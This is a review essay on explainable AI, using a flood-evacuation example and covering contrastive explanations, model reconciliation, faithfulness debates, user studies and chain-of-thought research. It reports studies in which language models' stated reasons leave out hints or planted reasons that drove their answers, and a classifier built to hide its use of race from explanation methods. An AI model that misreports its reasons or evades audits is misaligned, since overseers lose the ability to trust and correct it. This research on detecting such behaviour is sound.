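Madumal and colleagues let users pick the alternative action from a list. Planning software works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and its users often leave the alternative unstated when they ask about a plan. Suppose the software sends Eastside's buses to the hospital first, and an official asks why. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) observe in *Explainable Planning* that such a question often means "I would have done something else". The official might have sent the buses to the school first.

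Fox and colleagues suggest running the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the official's action and having the planner continue from there. The official can then see, for example, that going to the school first would take an hour longer or would leave patients behind. The planner may send the buses straight back to the hospital and resume its original plan, so they propose forbidding it to return to the earlier state. The comparison also has to use the measure the official has in mind, which may be cost even if the planner was minimising time.

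*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) takes a related approach, turning the question into a constraint, such as "the school must come before the hospital", and adding it to the planning problem. The foil need not be a complete plan. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) treats "why is this action not in the plan?" as a question about every plan that contains the action, and "why this plan?" as a question about all other plans.

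Showing that the alternative would take an hour longer justifies the plan but doesn't explain to the official why the alternative is slower. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) instead selects the factors behind an action that distinguish it from the foil. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs whose goals, information and ranking of options are written out, usually as a tree in which each goal branches into ways of achieving it.

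In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen with a staff card, from a colleague, Ann, or from a shop. It picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six factors: it wanted kitchen coffee, its own card was available, the kitchen was an option because there was a staff card to use, Ann was out, it ranks its own card above a colleague's, and it ranks the kitchen above the shop. If the user asks "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the program finds where those two choices branch apart in the tree of options and drops the factors that explain both. The two remaining factors are that its own card was available and that it ranks that card higher.

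A foil is valid only if the agent could have chosen it instead at that point. When the user names no foil, the program considers every valid one and leaves out a factor only if it is irrelevant to all of them. On 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive explanations stayed about the same length once full explanations exceeded ten factors.

Winikoff then tested whether people benefit from the shorter answers. Each participant received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Removing inattentive and inconsistent responses left 104 people.

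People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full ones. The median ratings out of 5 were 3.5 and 3.67 for contrastive explanations and 3.0 and 3.17 for full ones, although the paper elsewhere reverses the last two figures. Neither type changed trust significantly compared with no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation (*p* = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or too complex.

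When participants later compared the two types side by side, they preferred the full explanation in those same two scenarios, preferred the contrastive one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. A badly chosen foil may account for one of the two preferences for the full explanation. The contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot hadn't tossed the pancake to flip it, but participants may never have expected a toss. The explanation also left out that the pancake was ready to flip. This is a good reason to ask users what they expected instead of guessing.

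The study measured trust, confidence and how well people thought they understood, but not whether they could predict what the systems would do. A full explanation that lowers confidence is a failure if the system acted correctly, as Winikoff assumes these systems did, but the drop would be welcome if the system had made a mistake.

### Correcting the user's picture of the situation

An official may object to a plan because she wrongly believes, for example, that a road is still open. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that an AI planner should then explain its plan by correcting her understanding of the problem. In model reconciliation, the system compares its model with the user's and tells her only the differences she needs to know.

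One example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it can move safely. Its plan for moving a block is to pick it up, tuck in the arm, move, and put the block down. A user who doesn't know about the arm will think the second step is unnecessary. Her model is missing three facts that the robot's model contains: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires crouching, and tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch. Telling her the first fact is enough, because the robot's plan is then the best one in her model too.

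Formally, the system looks for the smallest set of corrections that turns the user's model *M*ᴴ into a model *M̂* in which the robot's plan *π*\* costs no more than the best available plan:

$$C(\pi^*,\hat{M})=C^*_{\hat{M}}$$

The AI system starts with the user's model and tries adding corrections, all true in its own model, until it finds the smallest set that explains its plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps the same basic definition. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati connect the method with Miller's findings. The method is social because it starts from what the user believes, contrastive because it shows that the plan is at least as good as the alternatives, and selective because it gives as few corrections as possible.

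The shortest explanation may stop being convincing once the listener learns more. Suppose a commander accepts a robot's long route after learning that one corridor is blocked. If she later hears that a fallen wall has opened a shortcut, but not that rubble blocks the shortcut too, the route will look wrong again. A longer explanation can prevent this by including every difference between her information and the robot's that could affect the plan.

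In a later study, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method in a mock search and rescue. A robot inside a damaged building plans routes for a commander outside, whose map predates the disaster. Rubble has closed some paths, and others have opened.

In the first part, 22 people took the robot's role and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve of the people only had to show that the route was possible and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10 also had to give as little information as possible, and they mostly marked the smallest sufficient set of differences, as the algorithm does. Some of the 22 compared the route's cost with that of routes the commander might have expected, which the algorithm doesn't do.

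In the second part, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available or merely possible. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation were usually right, and most participants said the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. But the results cover only people who asked for an explanation, so they don't show how many would have judged correctly without one.

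The robot could also avoid explaining by taking the route the commander expected. That route had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best route, which needed an average of 2.5 corrections to the commander's map. A compromise route with one correction had a cost of 8.5. Even when the robot took the best route on the commander's map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time, perhaps because they found it hard to work out the best route themselves. The method assumes that users can do this once they have the right facts.

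It also assumes that the system knows what the user believes. In the study, the robot had an exact copy of the commander's map. A flood agency has no record of what Eastside's residents believe about the river and the levee, and would have to ask them or guess.

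## The view that an explanation must first be true to the model

The explanations Madumal and colleagues generated for their StarCraft II agent helped people predict its actions, but may be wrong about why it took them. Researchers who put faithfulness to the model first would therefore hesitate to call them explanations of the agent.

People often ask for an explanation to decide whether to trust an output. An explanation that fits their expectations but misdescribes the model will do the most harm when the model is wrong. If a faulty sensor reports damage to Eastside's levee, for example, an explanation that cites heavy rain will make the evacuation seem reasonable, whereas one that cites the sensor reading gives an engineer something to check. The explanations that showed the wolf classifier was detecting snow were useful because they were implausible. A method designed to produce convincing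 explanations would probably have highlighted the animal's ears and muzzle.

### Testing faithfulness without asking people

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers shouldn't ask people whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation, so people can judge only whether it is plausible. Researchers have relied on indirect tests instead, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind them:

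- **Models that always give the same outputs reason in the same way.** A method fails if it explains two such models differently.
- **A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs has reasoned similarly.** A method fails if a slight change to the input leaves the output alone but transforms the explanation.
- **Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.** Researchers can then erase the parts that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes.

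The flood example shows that these assumptions can fail. The program with three separate alarms makes the same recommendations as the original, but for different reasons. The two inputs aren't independent, because together they raise the score by more than their separate effects combined. At a threshold of 25, erasing the high river doesn't change the recommendation, because the damaged levee alone scores 30. A test based only on the recommendation would therefore reject an explanation that correctly cites the river as part of the cause.

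Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some test of this kind. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will differ for some inputs. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide how faithful an explanation must be for each use. A judge weighing a prediction of reoffending needs a more faithful explanation than someone choosing a film.

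### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in 2018, arguing that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models and use models that people can read from the start. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be an equivalent model, and the organisation could use it instead. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the person relying on it doesn't know which cases those are.

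Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, proprietary software that US courts have used to predict reoffending. She and her colleagues found that a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Both the judge and the defendant can read such rules in full. Rudin argues that accurate models don't generally have to be opaque when the inputs are already meaningful, as age and income are. Her argument is harder to apply to photographs and text, where the most accurate models are large neural networks.

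Jacovi and Goldberg add that researchers have to test the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Many language networks compute attention weights, which determine how much each word affects the processing of the others, and researchers once treated these weights as a built-in explanation. Several teams later questioned this, and one showed how to train models that made the same predictions with different attention weights. A model that consists of a short list of rules doesn't have this problem, because all it does is apply the rules.

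### What feature attributions leave out

An attribution can be correct without showing how a model behaves. We can compare the flood model with a second one that combines the same two inputs differently.

| River | Levee | Original model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Sound | 20 | 20 |
| High | Sound | 40 | 65 |
| Low | Damaged | 30 | 55 |
| High | Damaged | 80 | 80 |

The second model gives Eastside the same score and the same Shapley values:

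- River: ½[(65−20) + (80−55)] = 35
- Levee: ½[(55−20) + (80−65)] = 25

With the evacuation threshold at 60, repairing the levee would avert the evacuation under the original model but not under the second, where the score falls only to 65. A resident who has only the two Shapley values can't tell which model is being used.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that the problem is general. For models as flexible as most neural networks, SHAP and other methods whose contributions add up to the output may do no better than random guessing at showing how the model would respond to a changed input. These methods may still work well in a particular case. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, which is more direct.

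Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Removing the river problem from Eastside lowers the score by 50, and removing the levee problem lowers it by 40. Adding each problem alone to the calm state raises the score by 20 for the river and 10 for the levee. All four numbers are correct. With more inputs, methods can disagree even about which input matters most. Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular methods often did, and that the data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between them. Even a single method can be inconsistent, as Martens and colleagues show with a credit applicant for whom two runs of SHAP with different random seeds gave different sets of important features.

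LIME and SHAP test a model on artificially altered inputs, which someone can also exploit to conceal what the model does. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built a classifier that used race to make decisions about real people but switched to a rule based on a harmless feature when it detected an artificial input. The explanations often cited that feature instead of race.

### AI rationalization

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed putting human expectations first. Their method, AI rationalization, generates the explanation a person would probably have given for the same behaviour, whether or not it describes how the system chose. They reasoned that people don't always have full access to their own reasons and may make up plausible ones when pressed, but that listeners still get some insight from these explanations.

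The researchers tried the method on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud, which produced 225 explanations of particular moves. The researchers used these to write a grammar that generates similar sentences, then trained a translation network to produce a sentence from the move and the game's state before and after it. The network's sentences matched the correct grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. This measures how closely the sentences resemble what human players would say. The network doesn't receive the values that the agent calculated when choosing its move.

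In a second study, 53 people imagined sheltering under a dome while robots fetched their food. They watched videos of three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationalizations, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numbers it had calculated for its options. Participants were significantly more satisfied with the rationalizing robot than with the one that announced its moves (*p* = 0.0059) or the one that displayed numbers (*p* < 0.001), and one participant said the rationalizing robot felt like a friend.

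Both sides can find support in this result. The numbers were the most faithful of the three accounts, and people liked them least, so faithfulness alone doesn't satisfy ordinary users. But none of the robots gave a faithful explanation in plain words, so the study can't show that people prefer an invented reason to a true one. It also measured satisfaction, not whether participants understood the robots or could predict what they would do.

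Ehsan and colleagues say that operators need explanations so that, when a robot fails, they can retrain it or report a bug. Rationalization is badly suited to this because the network would give the same sentence for any agent that made the same move in the same situation, even if a bug caused the move. Such a method still passes the first test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, since it can't explain two identically behaving agents differently.

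Ehsan and colleagues accept that rationalizations may need more accurate explanations alongside them. They also planned to study how inaccurate a rationalization can be before people lose confidence in the robot. A company that wanted to hide its robot's faults could use the results just as well.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the best-known evidence for the premise behind rationalization. In one study, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers asked.

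Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and instead infer them from general beliefs about why people choose one thing over another. An observer's guess may therefore be about as accurate as the person's own account. Newell and Shanks objected in 2014 that the shoppers may have reported their reasons correctly. If they looked at the pairs from left to right and the last one seemed best, its apparent quality was their reason, and its position only influenced how good it seemed.

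Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right, their finding doesn't justify designing machines to explain themselves inaccurately. The shoppers didn't know that the items' position had affected their choices. A developer who replaces an account of an agent's calculations with a more relatable story knows the story may be false, but the user usually doesn't.

### When language models give their own reasons

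A language model learns to write from human text, so it can easily produce the reasons a person would give. Many models also write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Recent experiments have tested whether these reasons reflect what determined the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models. The models answered each question first without a hint and then with one that favoured a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed it. In 10,276 cases, a written hint changed the answer to the one it favoured. Another language model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among types of hint, it was lowest when the hint said the model had given the same answer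 before (35.5%) and highest when the hint came from a stolen answer key (79.4%).

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young used a method that relied partly on matching key phrases, the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The models probably mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without making clear that the answer depended on the professor's opinion.

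Users may see only the final answer, which often left out the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the information. But the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, so many final answers may have given no reasons.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each request had an item, such as Einstein, that almost always appeared in the answer. The researchers then inserted a reason to leave that item out into the chain of thought, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were plausible (pseudoscientists had exploited Einstein's name) and others were extreme (the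 model hated humans). The item's frequency fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the kind of reason.

The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The models' replies disclosed the planted reason 14% to 71% of the time when it was plausible, but only 1% to 18% of the time when it was extreme. The other replies tended to give unrelated reasons, such as covering a range of scientific fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers seem to have asked why the item was missing even when it was still on the list.

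This closely resembles the stockings experiment, because in both the researchers know a cause and the explanation cites something more respectable. But the shoppers had no record of what had influenced them, whereas the planted reason was in the text. However, the models hadn't produced that reason themselves, so this experiment doesn't show how often they misreport their own reasons.

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Five language models then predicted what each model would decide in a similar case with one or two details changed, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

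$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% would remove 30% of the errors. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the errors, depending on the model. Explanations written by a different model that had made the same decision helped less, even when that model was stronger. This result contrasts with Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion about people, and suggests that language models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an observer lacks.

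However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve. Someone who had read only the first explanation could not have known that the victims' sex mattered. More generally, an explanation can help people predict a model's decisions without describing how the model reaches them.

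A chain of thought may also mislead readers about which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had models restart their reasoning 50 times from each step and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps mentioned a possible mistake. The first had no effect, but the second, which concerned the coordinates of a single point, increased the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%. Capable language models reading the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score the data allowed. Training a model for the task helped a lot with solutions that ended in a wrong answer and much less with correct ones.

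Better training could make stated reasons more faithful. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns against both stating something that isn't the model's true reasoning and leaving out something that affected the answer. *Position* (2026) suggests a test that developers could also use in training. They would change the factors that a chain of thought presents as decisive and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

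### Looking inside the model

Other researchers try to explain a model by studying its internal calculations directly, but this has been slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that researchers needed a few hours to understand the calculations behind a prompt of only tens of words, and that their tools captured only part of what the model did.

Recent work has made researchers more optimistic about understanding neurons, the individual units of a network. Many had thought that a neuron typically mixes unrelated concepts, so they trained a second model to separate the mixture into clearer features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could trace a model's calculations through its own neurons using about as few components as with those features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*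 (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable.

Two studies from November 2026 support this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in one language model have a single role or one that clearly dominates. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, although random text is an easy comparison. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated questions about password-cracking software and the Gospels, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

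These methods already have some practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models, though the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained to do so. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons can do something quite different in combination (Hindustan Times, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*). He also thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*).

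Research on a model's internals may also show what the model can report. A summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes a July 2026 finding by Anthropic that Claude can report on only a small part of its internal processing. If so, even an honest model's account of its reasons will never be enough by itself.

### A faithful account that nobody can use

Those who start from social science can accept most of this evidence. They reply that an explanation must be faithful, but that a faithful account explains nothing if nobody can use it. A complete list of what a network's neurons did would be faithful, but it wouldn't help a resident of Eastside.

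Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation has to leave things out, but faithfulness alone doesn't determine which omissions are harmless. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got a loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for much less money. This is true, but the bank leaves out that she would also have got the loan if she were a man. To judge whether an omission is misleading, we need to know what she wanted to find out and what she will infer from the answer. Miller's research is about these questions.

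The two views are therefore compatible when knowledge of how people explain things guides which true causes to give and how to present them. If a resident asks why Eastside has to evacuate and Westside doesn't, the damaged levee is both a faithful answer and the one she needs. Rudin's approach also benefits from this knowledge, because even a readable model may have dozens of rules when only one matters to the person asking.

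They conflict when the model's real reason seems a bad one to people. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) shows both agreement and conflict. Ten language models carried out two tasks, one of which was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to change its own judgement, and judged the edited version. The researchers counted an edit as faithful if the judgement changed, and measured how many of the edits fell within passages that people had marked as evidence.

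Model size had a correlation of 0.87 with faithfulness and 0.78 with agreement with people, so more faithful explanations were often more human-like too. (Larger models may simply be better at editing, since any edit that changed the judgement counted as faithful.) But when the researchers told the models to identify the main reasons for a judgement before editing, the edits agreed better with the human-marked passages and became less faithful. A developer who measured only agreement with people would have thought the explanations had improved.

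When the two conflict, faithfulness should come first in anything presented as an explanation of the model. Ehsan and colleagues' method could still help with justification, which doesn't depend on how the model worked. An official can tell residents that the river is high and the levee is damaged, and these are good reasons to leave if she has checked that they're true. She shouldn't say that the model relied on them unless she has checked that too.

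## The view that the right explanation depends on who asks and why

Faithfulness limits what an explanation may contain but leaves many choices. An engineer checking Eastside's levee sensor, a commander with ten minutes to decide and a resident packing a bag could get different true accounts of the same score. Miller would give each of them a contrastive explanation. Other researchers doubt that any single form suits everyone, and some doubt that a system can prepare a good explanation before interacting with the person who needs it.

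### Explaining as a joint activity

In *Explanation as a Social Practice* (2021), Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues criticise XAI for treating the explainee as a passive recipient. In their account, explainer and explainee build an understanding together. The explainer keeps checking how much the explainee has understood (monitoring) and adjusts the help accordingly (scaffolding). The explainee guides this by asking questions or looking puzzled. Both also bring society's expectations about their roles, such as who is supposed to explain and who may interrupt.

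Miller finds that explanations are social. In the conversational model he takes from Hilton, what the listener knows affects which causes the explainer mentions, but the question stays the same. Rohlfing and colleagues go further by allowing the question to change as well. A resident might ask why she has to leave, hear about the levee, and realise that she really wants to know whether her mother's care home is safe, which a better answer to her first question would not have told her.

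Miller accepts that the explainer will sometimes have to guess the foil. Conversation also helps here, because the other person can object if the guess is wrong.

In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) draw on the work of the organisational theorist Karl Weick to reach a similar position. Weick used "sensemaking" to mean the way people fit surprising events into a framework they already have. Kaur and colleagues argue that better explanations will never be enough by themselves, because much of what shapes a person's understanding lies outside the explanation. They imagine a doctor who sees a chart of the symptoms behind a predicted diagnosis. The chart doesn't show that the model was trained on few patients like this one, or that the nurses have noticed relevant symptoms in the visiting family.

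Weick listed seven properties of sensemaking, and Kaur and colleagues turn each into a claim about AI. For example, they claim that people given several explanations will adopt the one that supports a positive view of themselves, and that explaining a prediction before people have thought about it will hinder their understanding. They also claim that people who have a plausible explanation tend not to look for the accurate one, which is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's worry about convincing but false explanations.

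Kaur and colleagues propose remedies that involve the people around the system as well as the explanation. A diagnostic tool could show similar patients who had a different diagnosis, have each member of the care team review the case alone before they discuss it, and ask for a reason when someone disregards the prediction. These proposals are reasonable, but the case for them is theoretical. Kaur and colleagues illustrate each property with a story and don't claim that the property caused what happened in it.

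### What people ask

For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller interviewed 20 designers of AI products, using a bank of questions that users might ask. The table applies the bank's main types of question to Eastside, with the threshold at 60.

| Type | Question about Eastside | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What information does the model use? | River level and state of the levee |
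| Output | What does a score of 80 mean? | Evacuate, as for any score of 60 or more |
| Performance | How often is the model right? | Only records of past floods can show this |
| How | How does it score districts in general? | The full table of four scores |
| Why | Why does Eastside have to evacuate? | High river and damaged levee |
| Why not | Why can't Eastside stay, like Westside? | Eastside's levee is damaged |
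| What if | What if the river falls tomorrow? | The score drops to 30, so people can stay |
| How to be that | What would let people stay? | A sound levee or a low river |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the advice? | Neither input |

Only the "why not" question specifies a foil. Counterfactuals answer the last three, and no explanation of a single output can answer the question about performance. The question bank shows how varied the questions can be, but not how often people ask each one. Liao and colleagues based it partly on what existing XAI methods can answer, then consulted designers rather than the products' users.

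Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI: roles and stakeholders, desirements and challenges*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had worked with AI or autonomous systems, including former military staff, government scientists and consultants. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had, though the researchers had expected all 18 to want explanations. Only three said outright that they wanted to know how the AI works. The team, which included Gary Klein, turned the results into a "Playbook" for developers.

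Participants who wanted to understand a system often preferred to investigate it themselves. One described having to tell a commander, "I do not really know how this answer came out". To avoid this, the participant would change the inputs to see what happened, compare the tool's answer with a separate analysis, and sometimes decide not to use the tool. Others went to the engineers, including one who sat beside the developers because it is easier to ask "dumb questions" of someone you know.

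Eleven of the 18 participants wanted to know about the data behind the system or to see how it behaved in more situations. The group also spoke more about how a system works in general than about why it made a particular decision, whereas most XAI methods, including nearly all contrastive ones, explain particular decisions.

The interviews support the view that people need different explanations, but they are evidence against researchers' common assumption that developers need one kind and users another. All but two of the participants had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same things explained in the same way. Thirteen participants also talked about what other people needed to understand. Someone who has to brief a commander needs an explanation that will still make sense when it is passed on.

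### When people want an explanation

The same person may want an explanation at one moment and not at another. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, studied this with eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) from four countries. The controllers imagined managing a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict between aircraft and advised turning one and changing the altitude of another. The researchers described 11 goals a controller might have and asked, for each, whether the controller would need an explanation.

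All eight needed an explanation to write a report afterwards, and seven needed one to tell a supervisor why the decision was the safest option. Six needed one to learn from the AI, or to find out why it had given different advice on two conflicts that looked alike. Only half needed one when they disagreed with the advice. When the advice matched their own plan, seven didn't need an explanation, and the other wanted one only on request.

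Distrust of a system didn't always make controllers want explanations more. Five said they wouldn't need an explanation from a new system they weren't sure they could trust, partly because they would be sceptical of the explanation too.

The unanimous result for reports is less informative than it looks, because the goal was to document "your action and its rationale", which requires having a rationale. The controllers also ranked safety as the most important of the 11 goals, and reporting and talking to supervisors as the least important, although with so few people the differences in ranking weren't statistically significant (*p* = 0.098).

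The controllers wanted the AI's help with reports partly to justify their decisions. Two suggested that it could write the report in a way that protected them, and another that it could cite the relevant regulations. Doctors may have similar concerns because they are legally responsible for what happens to their patients, as Mansi and Riedl (2025) point out in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*. If the software supplies the reasons after a controller has decided by experience, the report could have the same fault as some British commanders' logs.

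Clinicians also look for explanations mainly when they disagree with the AI. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician expected to click for an explanation if the AI rated a patient as high risk and the clinician disagreed, but probably not if they agreed. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, clinicians said the need for an explanation also depends on the complexity of the case and the clinician's experience. A nurse thought software that assigns beds needs to explain less than software that diagnoses pneumonia, which doctors can confuse with other lung disease.

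Developers may not anticipate what users need from an explanation. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures.

The best form of explanation can also depend on its use. Winikoff describes a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations gave people no better understanding than ordinary answers to "why?". But people who read contrastive explanations were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. An inquiry might therefore benefit from contrastive explanations even if they didn't improve drivers' understanding.

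### Six styles compared

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, directly tested whether people prefer contrastive explanations. Their team gave each of 698 American adults one of six written scenarios: a refused loan, a late arrival predicted by a driving app, a favourable or unfavourable medical diagnosis, or a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. Everyone read six explanations of the AI's decision and ranked them. The table gives a flood example of each style.

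| Style | Flood version |
|---|---|
| Complete | The river is high and the levee is damaged |
| Counterfactual | With a sound levee, Eastside could have stayed |
| Contrast with someone else | Westside can stay because its levee is sound |
| Contrast with the past | Eastside could stay yesterday because the river was low |
| Similar case, full details | Northside also has a high river and a damaged levee, and it has to evacuate too |
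| Similar case, few details | Northside also has a damaged levee, and it has to evacuate too |

Across all scenarios, the complete explanation ranked highest for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness and overall preference. The similar case with few details ranked lowest on all five. This counts against Miller's argument that complete explanations are too great a burden and that laypeople will find contrastive ones more intuitive. Participants found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation, but still felt it helped them most to understand the decision.

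The order changed with the scenario. People refused a loan liked the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant best. For the late arrival, the contrast with the past did about as well as the complete explanation, and for the unfavourable diagnosis so did the contrast with a healthier person. (The paper's discussion says that contrastive explanations did worse in time-sensitive and win-or-lose situations, which contradicts these results.)

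A defender of Miller could cite this pattern as support. The driving app told people they would arrive 20 minutes later "than usual", so the message supplied the foil, and the explanation that compared the journey with a usual one did well. For someone refused a loan, the obvious foil is getting it. The foil for a film recommendation that someone likes is harder to identify. The experiment may therefore show that contrasts work when they match the question, as Miller would expect.

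The design also confounds contrast with length. All three contrastive styles were short, and the only explanation without a comparison was long, so participants may have preferred the complete explanation because it contained more information. They might have liked an equally detailed contrast just as much. The results do show that people often want more than the single factor that makes the difference.

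Participants' comments suggest that some of the variation is personal. Some disliked any comparison with other people, while others liked comparisons with people similar to themselves. But 135 participants judged the explanations at least partly by which facts they mentioned. Several people in the loan scenario preferred explanations that cited income because they already believed income matters. An explanation tailored to such preferences could confirm what people already think. The rankings also measure how well people felt they understood the decision, and nobody tested whether they did.

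Doctors and patients may also differ. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study using clinical scenarios in which both physicians and people standing in for patients valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. This fits the loan result, since a patient, like an applicant, may want to know what would have led to a different outcome. Medical training also seems to affect how much explanations sway people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which an AI's explanations made laypeople more likely to trust its diagnosis, whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker among clinicians.

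Explainers can combine styles, though ranking the styles assumes they have to choose one. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts who wrote their own explanations often combined several patterns. They might list the symptoms that support a diagnosis and add that the patient is a typical case.

### Answering follow-up questions

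A conversational system can choose an explanation after the user asks a question. In a typical design, a language model picks a suitable method from a fixed list. For example, it might pick feature attribution for "Which factors mattered most?" and a counterfactual for "What would have changed the decision?" A program then runs that method on the AI model and returns the result. Because the program computes the numbers, there is less risk of an invented explanation.

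In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how an applicant's score would change as one input varied. They generally read each explanation correctly. But when the researchers asked about something an explanation didn't show, participants often worked out an answer anyway, without noticing that the information was missing. For example, some used the shape of a curve to judge how important an input was.

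Participants could then get further explanations, first through a dashboard and then through a chatbot of the kind described above. Neither reliably corrected the mistakes. The chatbot answered each new question without addressing the person's earlier wrong conclusions.

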